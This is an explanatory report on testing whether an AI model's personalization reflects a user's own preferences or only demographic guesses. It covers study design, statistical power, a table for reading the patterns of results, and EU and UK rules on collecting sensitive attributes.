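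Evaluators should choose the main comparison before anyone sees the results, because a ladder with six predictors and several demographic groups allows many comparisons, some of which may show a gap by chance. Gupta published the data splits, the analysis code and ten main comparisons before running the models on the test users, and widened the intervals from 95% to 99.5% to account for making ten comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates such corrections and the sample-size calculation.

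### Users who are untypical of their group

An average gain of 5 points over the group guess could come mostly from people whom the group guess already fits. To check, the developer measures how far each user's picks are from the group average and reports results separately for typical and untypical users. This measurement should use the 20 pairs not used for scoring. Otherwise, someone who made a few odd picks by chance on the scored pairs would count as untypical, and every predictor would seem to fail on untypical people.

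The table compares two assistants with the same overall accuracy. The figures are again invented.

| Users | Inferred demographics | Assistant A, own history | Assistant B, own history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest third to the group average | 70% | 71% | 77% |
| Middle third | 64% | 68% | 70% |
| Furthest third | 55% | 65% | 57% |
| All | 63% | 68% | 68% |

Assistant A helps most when the guess based on a user's group is wrong, so it would be much better for Ana. Assistant B gains 7 points for typical users and 2 for untypical ones, as we would expect if it had mainly become better at guessing what a group likes.

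Each third has only about 167 users, so with a standard deviation of 0.32, the study could reliably detect only gains of about 7 points or more within a third. Detecting a 4-point gain among the least typical users would take about 1,500 users in total, or more pairs per person.

Five answers per person are too few to tell which people a system has learned. In Romanova and colleagues' main experiment, a tenth of the users accounted for 51% of the total effect of swapping histories, which could suggest that personalization works for a small minority. But when the researchers redistributed the results at random, their measure of concentration hardly changed (0.758 instead of 0.761), so the pattern could be due to chance.

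### What each pattern of results supports

The ladder shows how much a user's own history adds, and swaps and reversals help explain why. For each test user, the developer can change a stated attribute, reverse a preference, or do both, as in a conflict test. The developer can then compare the resulting changes in the output with the differences between identical reruns. These tests take no more of the users' time. Planting an artificial preference in some histories would also be a useful positive control.

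In the table, a tie means the interval is narrow enough to rule out any gain worth having. An interval from −3 to 5 points is inconclusive.

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Own history beats no history, ties with a similar user's | The gain came from topics, group knowledge or having any suitable history |
| Own history beats stated demographics, ties with inferred demographics | The history mostly revealed group attributes that the questionnaire missed |
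| Own history beats a similar user's, ties with a model trained without history | The other person's history did harm, and the user's own added nothing |
| Own history beats every impersonal predictor, but only for users seen in training | The model memorised its training users |
| Own history lowers rating errors, but shuffling its ratings makes no difference | The model learned how high the person rates, not what they like |
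| Unaffected by attribute swaps, unaffected by preference reversal | The model probably ignores what it has about the user, or didn't detect either change |
| Changed by attribute swaps, unaffected by preference reversal | The group guess overrules the person |
| Unaffected by attribute swaps, changed by preference reversal | The model follows the preference, though it may still infer the group from other clues |
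| Own history beats every impersonal predictor for held-out users, including untypical ones, and reversing a preference changes the output | The model learned something about the person beyond the listed demographics |

The last pattern is the best evidence that predictions alone can provide. A developer who finds it should still have users judge the assistant's own answers in a blind comparison, because an assistant may correctly predict that Ana will choose the shorter of two texts and still write her a long one.

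### Collecting sensitive attributes

Several of these tests require data on people's demographic groups, and the law restricts some of that data. *Article 4a*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the list of special categories in European data-protection law: racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, and genetic and some biometric data. Age, gender, education and income aren't on the list, although they are still personal data. A developer can therefore build most of the ladder without special-category data, but that version can't show whether the assistant is guessing from ethnicity or religion.

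Researchers can ask volunteers for explicit consent, but the people who refuse may differ from those who agree. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) provides another legal basis. It added an article to the AI Act that lets providers and deployers of any AI system process special-category data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do so. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

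Processing the sensitive data must be strictly necessary, and the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A test of whether an assistant gives worse career advice to users from one ethnic group seems to qualify. A developer who only wants to show that its personalization works would probably find the processing harder to justify. The developer must also explain why other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. That should be easier here than in most cases, because invented personas can't show what real people prefer. The developer must not share the sensitive data with any other party, which makes outside audits difficult. It must also delete the data once the bias has been corrected, so nobody can repeat the analysis.

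These rules also apply to guessed attributes. The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, has guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) titled *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* It covers anyone who intends to make an inference about a special category, however confident they are that the inference is correct. A baseline that infers religion from chats would therefore fall under the rules even if half of its guesses were wrong.

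Some inferences may be better left out even where they are legal. Zaman and Garimella asked their Indian participants about caste but never had the model guess it, because that could legitimize automated caste profiling. Developers can also limit what they publish. Gupta released a summary of the errors for each user that lets others recompute the averages and intervals without seeing anyone's ratings.

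EU law may soon change again. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the member states had agreed in October on their position on a separate reform that would make it easier to train AI on personal data.

### Small groups

Small groups are a problem even with consent. Only 59 of Zaman and Garimella's 1,057 users were over 44. With a standard deviation of 0.32, a study could reliably detect a gain in a group of that size only if the gain was at least about 12 points. With 20 users, the gain would have to be 20 points. The intervals also become unreliable when there are few users. *GYROval* cites about 50 clusters, which here means users, as the usual minimum. It also cites false-alarm rates of 8–12% instead of 5% with 11 to 20 clusters.

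The developer can recruit extra people from small groups and give them less weight in the overall average. If that isn't possible, reporting a small group's wide interval is better than merging the group with a larger one, because merging could hide the errors the test is meant to find. Publishing results for very small groups may also identify people, since only one participant may have a particular combination of age, race and education.

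### Preferences that change

A person's history shows what they used to want, which may have changed. If Ana asked for short answers in the spring but wants more detail now that she is about to buy a house, an assistant that learned her old preference will get her new picks wrong. *KuaiSearch* (2026), a dataset of shopping searches, compares users' recent interests with their own earlier behavior and with everyone's, and finds that preferences vary over time. An evaluation can check for such changes by predicting each person's picks once from the last three months of their history and once from an older period of the same length. If the recent history predicts their picks much better, the assistant should probably give old evidence less weight.

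Changing preferences also affect the top of the ladder, which is how often people repeat their own earlier picks. If the two sessions are only a few days apart, people may remember their picks, which raises the agreement. If the sessions are a year apart, real changes of mind will look like noise and make the assistant seem closer to the limit than it is. Having some participants repeat the task after one week and others after three months would show how much the interval matters. If agreement fell from 82% to 74%, the drop would be due to changing preferences, fading memory, or both.
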